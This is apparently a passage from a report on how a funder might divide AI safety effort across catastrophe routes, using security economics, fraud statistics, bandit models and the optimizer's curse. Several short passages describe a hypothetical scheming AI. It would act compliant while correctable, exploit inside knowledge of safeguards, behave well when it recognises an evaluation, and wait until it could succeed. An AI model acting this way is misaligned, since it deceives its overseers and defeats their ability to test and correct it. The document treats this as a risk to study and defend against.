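Böhme and Moore apply their model to payment cards in Britain. In the mid-2000s, British banks replaced signatures with "chip and PIN", in which the card carries a microchip and the customer types in a code. According to the 2009 paper, the change cost just over £1 billion. Fraud in shops, which had plausibly been the weakest link, fell. Losses from cards lost or stolen within Britain also fell, as the banks had expected.

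The banks did not foresee how quickly criminals would change methods. Criminals kept copying British cards, but used the copies at cash machines in countries that had not adopted chip cards. Losses on "card-not-present" sales, where the buyer gives the card details by internet, phone or post, rose much further than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began to issue devices that check a customer's PIN for online payments.

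The case illustrates the model more than it tests it, because Böhme and Moore rank the kinds of card fraud by hypothetical costs to the criminal. The record can show that fraud moved, but not that criminals always moved to the next cheapest method.

Figures published since then make it possible to follow the fraud for two decades. The table combines the industry's numbers for 2004 and 2008, from Electronic Payments International, with those for 2016 and 2025, from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, which represents British banks and other financial firms. Amounts are in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation.

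| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-not-present | 150.8 | 328.4 | 432.3 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 169.8 | 36.9 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 54.1 | 96.3 | 109.8 |
| Cards stolen in the post | 72.9 | 10.2 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Identity theft | 36.9 | 47.4 | 40.0 | 54.0 |
| Total | 504.8 | 609.9 | 618.1 | 594.9 |

Between 2004 and 2008, losses on lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell by £123 million, while card-not-present losses rose by £178 million. Counterfeit fraud fell at first, then grew again as criminals took copied cards abroad. Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%* reports that fraud abroad rose by 77 percent in 2007 to £207.6 million, or 39 percent of all losses on British cards.

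The new weak point abroad later closed. Counterfeit losses are now under 3 percent of their 2008 level, which UK Finance attributes to other countries adopting the chip. Card-not-present fraud's share of card losses rose from 30 percent in 2004 to 54 percent in 2008 and 71 percent in 2025. Banks have added one-time passcodes to online payments, but criminals now trick customers into giving them the codes. The average loss per case still fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, although the number of cases more than doubled.

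The £1 billion did more than move fraud around. Criminals found new weak points, but these have not made up for the ones they lost. People were spending much more by card, and fraud fell from 0.14 percent of card spending in 2004 to 0.12 percent in 2008, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009). UK Finance gives a ratio of 0.084 for 2016 and 0.057 for 2025, apparently also in percent. If so, criminals now take less than half as much of each pound spent on cards as they did in 2004.

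Part of the fraud may also have moved away from cards. In authorised payment fraud, a criminal persuades the account holder to send the money, so neither a chip nor a PIN protects against it. British losses from it rose from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025, nearly as much as all card fraud. Fraud that diverts a payment meant for someone else, which banks can catch by checking the name on the account, fell, while fraud in which the victim willingly pays a fake seller or investment fund rose. But comparable figures only begin in 2020, so they do not show how much of this replaced card fraud. Victims of investment scams may also take years to notice, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 probably began earlier.

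The model has a single attacker who uses only the cheapest threat, so losses occur only at the weakest point. In the British card figures, by contrast, many criminals with different skills commit several kinds of fraud at once, and the losses add up. A defence can then be worth having even if it doesn't protect the weakest point.

### When the defender does not know what the attacker wants

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who has to protect several locations against an attacker with unknown preferences. Bier (2005) explains the reasoning with less mathematics in a report of the same name. In most earlier models, the defender's best choice was to spend all or nearly all of the budget on the most vulnerable or most valuable target. Bier considers this unrealistic, and points out that nobody would spend a whole national security budget on defence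 against smallpox, because terrorists might not have the virus or might fear infecting their own communities.

In the simplest version, there are two locations and the attacker can strike one. The defender first decides how much to protect each, knowing only how likely various attacker preferences are. The attacker sees these defenses, multiplies the value it places on each location by the chance that an attack there would succeed, and strikes the location with the higher result. As in the earlier two-route example, the defender's uncertainty is often a reason to divide the budget.

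The best allocation can leave a location with no protection at all. If an attack there would do much less damage than an attack on the other location, and the attacker probably cares less about it too, all the money should go to the other location, even if an attack on the unprotected one is certain to succeed. This is more likely to be the best choice when the budget is small and the locations differ a lot in value. Bier criticises American counterterrorism grants on these grounds, because Congress had guaranteed each state 0.75 percent of the money, which gave Wyoming more per person than New York.

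Making one site more secure can increase the expected damage, even if the protection is free, because it can divert the attacker to a site where an attack would do more harm. Suppose a successful attack would do 100 units of damage at a major site and 10 at a minor one, and that attacks on the major site succeed half the time. As far as the defender knows, the attacker's value for each site is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If attacks on the minor site also succeed half the time, the attacker is equally likely to choose either site, and the expected damage is 27.5 units. If protection reduces the success rate at the minor site to 10 percent, the attacker chooses the major site with probability 0.9, and the expected damage rises to about 45 units.

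These numbers hold only if the attacker is certain to strike somewhere. Bier also considers attackers who have better alternatives or fear retaliation, and who attack only if they expect to gain enough. Better protection can then deter an attack as well as redirect it. If the attacker initially gives up little by attacking, a small increase in what it gives up makes defences more worthwhile, because they can now deter the attack. If attacking is already very unattractive, a further increase makes defences less worthwhile, because there will probably be no attack to stop. Bier notes that countries spend little on defending themselves against their allies, which fits this second case.

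When there are very many similar targets, even a defender with no spending limit should protect none of them, because the chance that any particular one will be attacked is too small to justify the cost. The defender can instead protect a few targets that stand out, or make all attacks more costly for the attacker. For AI-aided weapons, this would favour work that makes every attack harder, such as controls on dangerous materials, over guarding each place where someone might use the weapon.

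The model also predicts that defenders who act separately will spend too much. Each has a reason to push the attacker towards the others, which leads to what Bier calls a "security race". By contrast, the separate builders of Varian's city wall did too little. AI companies could be in either position. If one company makes its models refuse dangerous requests, a malicious user may turn to another company's model, and the refusals then help the first company's reputation more than they help the public. If the companies share what they learn about attackers, each one's work protects the others, so all of them may do too little.

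A defender in this model should announce its defences, since an attacker who knows about them will choose a less damaging target or none. But Bier notes that an airline with too few air marshals for every flight does better to keep secret which flights have one, and that some computer hackers prefer well-defended targets for the challenge. The model also leaves out how hard the attacker tries, an objection Hausken raises in *Choosing what to protect*. Zhuang and Bier (2007) include the attacker's effort in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*. They find that stronger defences can make an attacker give up because an attack has become less worthwhile, or try harder to make up for the lower chance of success.

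### Strategic risks and chance risks

Zhuang and Bier wanted to help governments divide one budget between terrorism and natural disasters. Terrorists, unlike storms, study defences and adapt to them. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows how this difference changes the best way to protect a set of sites. Money to guard against chance ("probabilistic risk") should go to the sites where it does the most good on average, while money to guard against an opponent ("strategic risk") should be spread to lower the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites.

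In an invented example, three sites could suffer damage of 30, 20 and 10 units. The defender has 20 units of money, and each unit spent on a site removes one unit of possible damage there. In one case, a storm hits one of the sites, with probabilities of 10, 40 and 50 percent respectively. In the other, an attacker strikes the site where the most damage is possible.

| Where the 20 units go | Expected damage from the storm | Damage from the attacker |
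|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.0 | 30 |
| 0, 10 and 10 (best against the storm) | 7.0 | 30 |
| 15, 5 and 0 (best against the attacker) | 12.5 | 15 |
| In proportion to possible damage | 10.7 | 20 |

The plan that is best against the storm does nothing against the attacker, because it leaves the first site as it was. Golany and colleagues point out that the proportional division, which is common in practice, is not the best answer to either problem. In this example, it is second best against both, so someone who did not know which they faced might reasonably choose it. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) studies the related case of an attacker who may be only partly strategic.

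The attacker in this example also gives a reason for the strict weakest-link structure. If an attacker can see every weakness and always uses the worst one, the overall danger equals the largest single danger, even when the dangers have no statistical overlap. This reason doesn't apply to risks that arise by chance.

The same test can sort the five routes to AI catastrophe, but the result for takeover depends on what kind of system causes it.

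| Route | Does anything choose the weak point? |
|---|---|
| AI-aided weapons | Yes. A malicious user chooses the model, the method and the weapon. |
| Seizure of power with AI | Yes. The plotters choose which institutions to target, and when. |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | A scheming system would. A system that does harm by mistake would not. |
| Military escalation | Mostly not, if the cause is a false alarm or a misread signal. |
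| Gradual disempowerment | No. Many separate decisions add up to the loss of human influence. |

A scheming system behaves as its developers want while they can correct it, so that it can pursue other goals later. If it were also good at planning, it would be an unusually dangerous attacker, because it might have inside knowledge of the safeguards. Systems without such plans could still cause catastrophes, for example by failing unexpectedly after people gave them control of something important. The likelihood the funder assigns to scheming therefore affects how to spend money on this route, as well as how much to spend.

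An attacker can choose only among the options they have. A terrorist can choose between weapons, but cannot choose to bring about gradual disempowerment. The strict structure therefore applies to each attacker's options, not to the whole list of routes. If the attackers and the accidents are independent of one another, survival probabilities multiply as before.

For example, suppose a malicious user could cause a catastrophe by one method with a 12 percent chance of success or by another with 8 percent, and a scheming AI system could get past one safeguard with a 20 percent chance or another with 15 percent. Each will try the better option. Suppose also that military escalation carries a risk of 6 percent and gradual disempowerment a risk of 10 percent. The overall chance of survival is then 0.88 × 0.80 × 0.94 × 0.90, or about 0.60. Taking one percentage point off the scheming system's better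 option raises that chance by 0.74 points, while taking one point off the military risk, the smallest of the four, raises it by 0.63. Taking one point off either attacker's second option does not change the chance of survival.

In this example, the gains are similar across routes, so a funder choosing between them should compare what each reduction costs. Within a strategic route, a funder should look for the attacker's best option and be wary of easy progress on the others. When the best option is uncertain, the marginal-value rule still works if the funder replaces the chance that a route is worst with the chance that an attacker would pick a given option.

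The separation is less clear-cut than the example suggests. A scheming AI system might have several routes available, such as designing a weapon or helping a group of plotters who trust it. The same attacker could then choose among those routes, so the strict structure would apply across them. The more capable and independent AI attackers become, the more of the list they could choose from, and the stronger the case for working on the worst route first.

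### When an attack may be the last

Böhme and Moore's defender can wait because each attack costs only 2.5 percent of the asset's value. The strategy relies on attacks to show where to invest. When sigma is 1 and the defender starts with the recommended 9 defences, the chance of at least one successful attack is over 93 percent. A company may accept such losses in order to learn where to invest. But if the first successful attack destroyed the asset, the defender would have no later round in which to use what it had learned.

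For catastrophic risks, then, the single-decision version of the model is more relevant, and the loss should be much larger than $25,000. As the example with a loss of $250,000 showed, a defender in that position should buy many defences in advance, even when very uncertain about which will matter. The lesson from the repeated game, that an uncertain defender should start with less and wait, does not apply here.

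Defenders can still learn from near misses, which reveal a weak point without causing the catastrophe. An attempt may fail, or someone may use the same weakness to do limited harm. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems may be examples. Defenders can also pay people to attack a system under conditions where success does no damage, but this reveals the weak point only if the testers search about as well as a real attacker would.

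Some routes are likely to produce more near misses than others. People who try to misuse AI will often be incompetent, and their failures can show which methods they tried. False alarms can provide similar evidence about military escalation. A scheming system would have good reason to wait until it was likely to succeed, so the most capable ones might give few warnings. Gradual disempowerment has no separate attacks to count. A funder who moved money only in response to near misses would therefore tend to neglect scheming and gradual disempowerment, even if their residual risk were large.

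Bier suggests that occasional small or moderate attacks may show that a defence is working, because it has pushed attackers away from more damaging targets. If safeguards against AI-aided biological weapons led malicious users to commit fraud instead, the number of incidents could rise while the risk of catastrophe fell. To distinguish this from a real increase in danger, a funder would need to know what the attackers originally wanted to do and whether their methods could work on a larger scale.

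## When to move effort as estimates change

Rebalancing means moving effort between routes as estimates of their residual risk change. Suppose a funder thought last year that takeover by misaligned AI carried a 30 percent risk and AI-aided weapons 20 percent, and put most of the budget into preventing takeover. This year the funder thinks weapons are the worst route. How many people should move to work on weapons depends on why the estimate changed.

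### Why the worst route changes

The work may have succeeded. If a year of research has cut takeover risk to 19 percent, the two routes are almost level and only a small move is justified. If everyone moved to weapons, takeover would become the worst route again once weapons risk fell by more than a point. The funder should work on both routes to keep the two risks level, as in the known case, and can plan this well ahead. Some staff may have to stay on takeover to hold the risk down, for example if a safety method needs fresh work for each new model.

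Alternatively, better AI may have raised another risk. If new models have pushed weapons risk to 35 percent while takeover risk stays at 30, the gap will probably keep growing, because developers keep releasing more capable models. The funder should then consider how large each risk will be by the time the people who move are ready to do useful work. This may mean starting to move people before a growing risk becomes the largest.

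An estimate may also change because new evidence corrects an old error, perhaps by showing that takeover risk was only 10 percent all along. Such a correction can come suddenly and may justify a large, immediate shift of effort, depending on how much the funder trusts the evidence. Money already spent on takeover should not affect the decision. Unlike growth in capabilities, a correction gives no reason to shift effort in advance, because corrections to a well-made estimate should average out to zero. Anyone who expects the next study to raise the estimate for weapons should already have raised it.

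Successful work and correcting an earlier overestimate can be hard to tell apart, because both lower the risk estimate for the route the funder has been working on. Writing down in advance how much a year of work should achieve helps. If the funder expected a fall of 5 points and the estimate fell by 20, the old estimate was probably too high, though the work may also have gone unusually well.

### The value of knowing which route is worst

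In the two-route example, with odds of 60 to 40 that A is the worst route, the best split of one unit of budget leaves an expected risk of 23.8 percent. Knowing the worst route in advance lowers it to 14.7 percent. Reaching 14.7 percent without that knowledge would take about 1.96 units, nearly double the budget. If the funder had to buy the information out of the original unit, it would be worth paying up to 48 percent of that unit.

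Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose a test indicates which of the two routes is worse, and is equally accurate whichever route that is. The table shows the expected risk if the funder sees the result before allocating the unit.

| How often the test is right (%) | Expected risk (%) |
|---|---|
| No test | 23.8 |
| 60 | 23.3 |
| 80 | 19.8 |
| 90 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 14.7 |

The 60 percent test is worth only half a point because it hardly changes what the funder does. If it points to B, the odds become even and the funder splits the money equally instead of 70 to 30. The 80 percent test is worth eight times as much because, after either result, the funder puts nearly all the money on the route it indicates.

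Information also loses value as the funder spends the budget. If the funder has spent half of it before learning for certain which route is worst, expected risk can still fall to 18.5 percent. That reduction is a little over half the gain from knowing at the start.

Evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, are best suited to detecting growth in capabilities, such as whether a new model can give more help with weapons than the last one did. They provide less evidence about gradual disempowerment, which also depends on how companies and governments use AI. A scheming system might behave well because it recognised the test, so a good result should lower the estimated risk of takeover less than it otherwise would.

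Forecasts can help estimate how long a route is likely to stay the worst, which evaluations don't establish. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe in time to learn from it, but forecasters can also predict nearer events, such as when a model will pass a particular evaluation, and so build a track record that funders can judge. Incident reports show what goes wrong outside the laboratory, but their number depends partly on how willing people are to report, and routes that produce few near misses will produce few reports.

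A funder can also learn about a neglected route by working on it. Suppose the funder is 80 percent sure that A is the worst route. Under the marginal-value rule, the funder would spend the whole budget on A, leaving an expected risk of 19.8 percent. But if spending a tenth of the budget on B would also reveal which route was worst, the funder could spend the rest on that route and bring expected risk down to 16.0 percent. The first tenth does less direct good on B than on A, but what the funder learns more than makes up for the difference. A small team might discover, for instance, that a widely feared attack doesn't work, or that a widely used safeguard is easy to get around.

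Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, study work of this kind in computer security. They extend the iterated weakest link model to include reviews and tests that a company carries out before releasing software. These uncover flaws, which the company fixes, and also give it a better idea of which weak points remain. A company that knows the exact order of its weak points earns a return of 33.5 percent on its security spending, while a very uncertain one earns 25.1 percent. With eight reviews and 24 tests, the uncertain company earns 44.6 percent, which is more than certainty alone would bring. (Böhme and Moore reported 51.5 percent for the case with certainty, so the differences between these figures mean more than their levels.)

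Only part of that gain comes from information. In the formula that Heitzenrater and colleagues chose, this many reviews and tests makes each successive weak point cost about $3,600 more to attack than the last, up from $1,000. Only three weak points are then worth attacking, compared with 11 before. More checking eventually costs more than it saves, and the return falls to 42.6 percent with 25 reviews and 25 tests.

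### Switching costs and the no-move band

A switching cost is the output lost when people, money or infrastructure move from one route to another. Suppose a move costs a team half a year of output, and the new route will stay the worst for two years. A team that stays where it is does two years of work on the old route, while a team that moves does a year and a half on the new one. The move pays only if the marginal value of work on the new route is at least 2/1.5, or 1.33, times that on the old one. If the new route will stay worst for only one year, the ratio must be at least 1/0.5, or 2. In general, if the new route stays worst for T years and the move costs c years of output,

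required ratio = T / (T − c).

If moving loses a team half a year of work, the required ratio falls to 1.11 when the new route stays worst for five years. If it stays worst for only six months, no ratio is high enough to justify moving. The formula leaves out the time lost in moving back. Suppose the old route becomes the worst again after two years, and work on it is then as valuable as work on the new route is now. A team that returned would lose another half year of that work, and the required ratio would rise from 1.33 to 2.

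These ratios create a band of estimates within which a team should stay on its current route. Suppose there are two routes, A and B, and a year of one team's work would lower either route's risk equally if that route were the worst. The ratio of marginal values is then the ratio of the two routes' chances of being worst. With a required ratio of 1.33, a team on A should move to B only if A's chance of being worst drops below 43 percent, and a team on B should move to A only if that chance rises above 57 percent. If the new route would stay worst for only one year, the band widens to between 33 and 67 percent. Two funders with the same estimates can therefore both be right to keep their teams where they are, even if the teams are on different routes.

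When a funder divides a whole budget, the band applies to the split. In the two-route example, suppose the budget is the next two years of existing staff's work, and 70 percent of the staff work on route A. New evidence lowers the chance that A is worst from 60 to 55 percent. If staff could switch routes without losing any work, the best split would now be 60 to 40. But with a required ratio of 1.33, no move is worthwhile while A has between 46 and 74 percent of the staff, so the funder should leave everyone in place.

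If the chance falls to 50 percent, the band runs from 36 to 64 percent and the present split lies outside it. The funder should move about 6 percent of the staff, just enough to get back inside the band. Moving more would lose more output than it gained, even though an equal split would be best if moving staff didn't reduce output.

This advice to stop near the edge of the band depends on diminishing returns. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012) solves a related problem for an investor who pays a fixed cost per share traded and can hold only a limited number of shares. The investor's best strategy is to do nothing until the predicted return passes a threshold, which depends on the cost of trading, and then to switch from the largest allowed bet in one direction to the largest in the other. A funder with constant returns would likewise move everyone or no one.

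A funder can rebalance by directing new recruits instead of moving existing staff. If 70 people work on A and 30 on B, sending the next 40 recruits to B makes the two equal. But recruits who change subject can face difficulties too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes outside their old discipline were at a disadvantage in admissions, even though they had not yet built up the expertise and contacts that an established scientist would lose by switching. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who published in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions disadvantage, so established researchers may be able to help newcomers enter a neglected area.

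### Evidence on the cost of changing fields

The half year in these examples is invented. The best evidence on what researchers lose by switching comes from science in general rather than AI safety. Nature Asia (2025) summarises a study by Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and colleagues of 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and 1.7 million American patents. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. Papers that marked a large change of direction were harder to publish and less likely to be among the 5 percent most cited.

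The same researchers studied scientists who turned to COVID-19 research. Papers on the disease generally had a high impact because many people needed the information, but the impact fell sharply the further scientists had moved from their usual fields. For a funder in an emergency, this favours moving people from neighbouring subjects first. Biosecurity researchers, for example, would probably lose less impact by moving to work on AI-aided weapons than specialists in AI training methods would.

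*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) is more favourable to moving. It follows scientists through the rise of deep learning, the approach behind most current AI, and measures how closely each scientist's new work resembled their old work. After 2013, those who moved further from their earlier work produced fewer papers but had more influence. The penalty for staying put grew over the following decade. Most scientists still moved only a moderate distance.

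These results fit the switching formula if deep learning was a lasting change, because people who moved then had many years to make up for the lost output. But scientists choose whether to move, so those who moved may have been more talented or better placed than those who stayed. Citations also measure influence on other researchers, and a paper can be influential without lowering anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. So neither study provides a value of c that a safety funder could use in the formula.

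### Adjusting part of the way

The no-move band suits cases where the cost of moving people rises in proportion to the number who move. If the cost rises faster than that, spreading a large move over several years costs less. For example, a small research area might be able to train five newcomers in a year but not fifty, because it has too few experienced people to supervise them.

Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, solve this problem for an investor. Each period has a target, the portfolio that the investor would hold if trading were free, and the target moves as new signals about returns arrive. Trading costs are quadratic, so a trade twice as large costs four times as much. The best policy has the form

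new position = (1 − k) × old position + k × aim,

where k is a fixed fraction that gets smaller as trading gets more expensive. The aim is a weighted average of today's target and the targets that the investor expects in later periods, with less weight on those further away.

Suppose a safety funder's k is one half and today's target also gets half the weight in the aim. (In this model the two fractions are equal if the investor doesn't discount the future.) Work on weapons has 30 percent of the staff, which matches today's target, but the funder expects the target to be 50 percent from next year on. The aim is therefore 40 percent, and the funder should raise the weapons share to 35 percent this year, although today's estimates alone would justify no change. If the forecast is right, the share rises to 42.5 percent next year and about 46 percent the year after.

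Signals that last should also get more weight than signals that fade. With the same fractions, a signal that loses half its strength each year should move the aim two thirds as far as it would if moving were free, while one that loses a tenth each year should move it 91 percent as far. A steady rise in what models can do would probably count as a lasting signal, and a burst of concern after one incident as a fading one.

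Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen tested their policy on the prices of 15 commodities from 1996 to 2009. The policy combined signals with half-lives of about 2, 206 and 700 days. After trading costs, its return relative to risk was about 20 percent higher than that of the best policy that considered only one period at a time. They estimated the signals from the same years, so an investor at the time would probably have done less well, but the comparison still illustrates the benefit of weighting signals by how long they last.

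The advice to anticipate changes and favour lasting signals should also apply to safety research, because a team that moves slowly will still be on its new route when the estimates change again. Moving a fixed fraction every year makes sense only if costs are close to quadratic. Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen note that fixed or proportional costs lead to periods without trading. Setting up a laboratory has a large fixed cost. A funder who faces both fixed and quadratic costs might reasonably leave small gaps alone and close large ones in stages.

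Other assumptions fit AI safety less well. Returns in the basic model depend on signals that the investor cannot influence, whereas successful safety work changes which route is worst. The investor can also use thousands of days of prices to estimate how quickly each signal fades. A funder has no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and would have to use the reason for each change in an estimate to judge how long the change is likely to last.

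### Routes that change while nobody works on them

In a bandit problem, a decision maker has several projects and can work on only some of them at a time. In the classic version, a project stays exactly as it was while nobody works on it. Gittins and Jones showed that when later rewards count for less than earlier ones in this version, the decision maker should always work on the project with the highest index, a number that depends only on that project. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews what happens when projects can change while nobody works on them.

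In Peter Whittle's restless bandit model (1988), projects keep changing whether or not anyone works on them. This is closer to a safety funder's position, because the risk from weapons can grow while everyone is working on takeover. Whittle's index for a project is the payment per period that would make the decision maker indifferent between working on it and leaving it alone. Suppose a year's work on route A would lower its risk by 2 points, and the risk would otherwise stay the same. Route B's risk would rise by 3 points without work and stay the same with it. If the changes are permanent and each point matters equally, the index for the year is equivalent to 2 points for A and 3 for B. B should come first, even though work on it appears to achieve nothing and A's risk may be higher.

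Whittle's rule is to work on the projects with the highest indices, but it isn't always the best policy. Niño-Mora explains that some projects have no well-defined index, and that finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general, even if the projects' changes are perfectly predictable. Whittle expected the rule to come close to the optimum when there are very many projects, and Weber and Weiss (1990) proved part of the argument in *On an index policy for restless bandits*. They compared the best policy that works on exactly m of n projects with one that only has to average m, and found that the reward per project becomes the same as m and n grow. This result is little help to someone choosing among five routes, but it could matter to a foundation with hundreds of grants.

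The model also assumes that rewards from separate projects add up and that each project changes independently of the others. Adding is reasonable if routes are independent and their risks are small, because overall risk is then close to the sum of the separate risks. It isn't reasonable under the strict weakest-link structure, because the value of work on one route depends on whether another is worse, and no index based on one route alone can account for that. Cross-cutting work would break the independence assumption, as would a new AI model that raises the risk of both weapons and takeover. The standard version also has no switching cost and assumes that the decision maker can see the state of every project.

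Even under the strict structure, a funder has to allow for what happens to routes nobody is working on. Suppose takeover risk is 20 percent and weapons risk is 15 percent. Without work, takeover risk stays the same and weapons risk rises by 3 points a year. One team can either lower takeover risk by 2 points a year or hold weapons risk steady. If the team starts on takeover, both risks will be 18 percent after a year.

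If moving takes half a year and the team leaves takeover only when weapons risk is as high as takeover risk, weapons risk will reach 19.5 percent by the time the team starts work on it, and overall risk will stay at that level. If the team leaves after about eight months instead, takeover risk stops falling at 18.6 percent, and weapons risk reaches the same level just as work on it begins. Leaving early therefore lowers overall risk by almost one percentage point, even though takeover is still the worst route when the team leaves. The benefit depends on a reliable forecast of how fast weapons risk will rise. If it rose much more slowly than forecast, the team would have left takeover too soon.

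### Committing before the facts are known

Moving effort as evidence arrives is worthwhile only if the evidence would change the best choice. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines how much a regulator loses by fixing in advance how compute is split among safety research, capability research and customers. The split is not between risk routes, and the only catastrophe in the model is loss of human control over AI.

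In the main scenario, an AI company starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent in serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent if the company keeps these shares, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project rather than from data. The regulator can change the shares but has to limit the loss of service to customers and the delay to new capabilities.

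The regulator doesn't know how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its results still apply to stronger models, and whether it also advances capability, among other things. The regulator picks constant shares by minimax regret.

In the ten cases where safety research does not advance capability, the fixed shares never leave the probability of catastrophe more than 0.28 percentage points above what an informed regulator's choice would leave. Knowing how productive the research is would hardly change which shares are best. If safety research also advances capability, the gap is much larger, from 7.2 to 10.7 points across 12 variants of the scenario. Extra safety research then delays progress less and burdens customers less, so an informed regulator could choose more of it. In the main case where customers can use all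 the compute that becomes available once capability research ends, learning whether this spillover exists would cut the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

The low regret comes from comparing constant shares on a limited grid, and some allocations off the grid do better. Low regret also doesn't mean the fixed shares are safe. In one of the 13 cases, where danger continues after the 18 months, the probability of catastrophe is over 99 percent.

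In the two-route example, by contrast, learning that B is the worst route reverses the best allocation, so committing early raises expected risk by 9.1 points. A funder deciding how much to spend on evidence could start by listing the findings that would change its allocation. In Gan's model, that list would include whether safety work advances capability, but not the exact productivity of the research.

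A fixed plan can also include changes over time. When the technology is known, the best constant shares that take compute only from customers lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. A schedule with the same limit on lost services lowers it to 51.0 percent. It starts with more than a third of compute in safety and cuts that share in stages to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, and customers lose less when compute is diverted early because the models are weaker and there is less compute to serve customers with. The company can set this schedule at the start because the gain comes from the timing of the work rather than from anything the company learns along the way.

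## How reacting to the latest estimate overcorrects

Overcorrecting means moving more effort, or moving it sooner, than the evidence justifies given the drawbacks of moving. A funder who always sends the budget to the route with the highest latest estimate is likely to overcorrect, even if every estimate is made honestly. The highest estimate is usually too high, it may be out of date by the time anyone acts on it, and nobody knows exactly how much a given move will achieve. The risk figures in the examples are again invented.

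### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose there are five routes, and their true risks average 10 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points. The funder sees only estimates, each with an independent error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the risks and errors are normally distributed, the highest of the five estimates averages 14.9 percent, but that route's true risk averages only 12.5 percent.

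Although each estimate is unbiased on its own, picking the highest leads to an overestimate, because a route can rank first by being dangerous, by having a large positive error, or both. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it can be substantial. The paper is about businesses that choose the investment with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed. For a safety funder, the disappointment is that work on the route with the highest estimated risk lowers overall risk less than expected before another route becomes the worst.

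The top estimate is most inflated when the routes are about equally dangerous. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three evenly spaced options. By those figures, with an error of 3 points, the top estimate would be about 2.5 points too high if the three routes were equally dangerous, 1.6 points too high if their true risks were 3 points apart, and only 0.2 points too high if they were 9 points apart. The overestimate also grows with the number of routes. With ten routes instead of five, the highest estimate would average 16.5 percent, while the true risk of that route would average 13.3 percent.

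The remedy is to pull each estimate back towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Take a route with an estimate of 16 percent, 6 points above average. Those 6 points are the sum of a true difference and an error. In this example, true differences and errors vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the 6 points, and the best guess for the true risk is 13 percent. In general,

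best guess = average + shrinkage factor × (estimate − average),

shrinkage factor = (true spread)² / [(true spread)² + (error spread)²],

where each spread is a standard deviation. Here the factor is 9/(9 + 9), or one half, which turns the top estimate of 14.9 into 12.5.

Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a 2011 forum post, point out that shrinkage doesn't usually change which option ranks first if all the estimates are equally reliable. But it does narrow the gaps between them. Suppose the two highest risk estimates are 15 and 11 percent, and each unit of effort lowers a risk by one percentage point. A funder who took the estimates at face value would put 4 units into the top route before splitting effort with the second. If shrinkage lowers the estimates to 12.5 and 10.5 percent, the funder should put in only 2 units before splitting.

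*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of the same problem in randomised experiments, finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. A funder choosing only where to send the next team may need no correction if all the estimates are equally reliable, but a funder deciding how many teams to send, or how large the whole budget should be, needs one.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

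If some estimates are less reliable than others, shrinkage can also change how the risks rank. Suppose the estimate for AI-aided weapons is 14 percent with an error of 1.5 points, and the estimate for gradual disempowerment is 16 percent with an error of 6 points. The shrinkage factors are 0.8 and 0.2, so the best guesses are 13.2 percent for weapons and 11.2 percent for disempowerment. A funder who ignored the spread of true risks would give disempowerment a 63 percent chance of being the worse risk, but with shrinkage the chance is 25 percent.

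The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a charity evaluator with the same two factors. Half of the 30 projects had well-grounded estimates and half had speculative estimates with errors four times as large, but the true benefits had the same spread in both groups. The project with the highest estimate was speculative 93 percent of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A donor who ignored the speculative projects and picked the grounded one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as a donor who picked the highest estimate overall. After shrinkage, the evaluator chose a grounded project 90 percent of the time and chose the right kind of project 75 percent of the time.

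Speculative routes do not always need an extra discount. The factor depends on the ratio of the two spreads, so a route with large errors needs no extra discount if the true risk of similar routes also varies widely. A route with a low shrunken estimate can also have a small chance of very high risk, which the marginal-value rule would count.

Estimates of catastrophic risk can be much noisier than those in these examples. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal shows a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. When estimates differ this much, it makes more sense to use ratios than percentage points. Suppose true risks typically differ from one another by a factor of 3, and estimates typically miss by a factor of 10. Applying the formula to logarithms gives a shrinkage factor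 of about 0.19. An estimate ten times the typical risk would then suggest a true risk only about 1.5 times the typical one.

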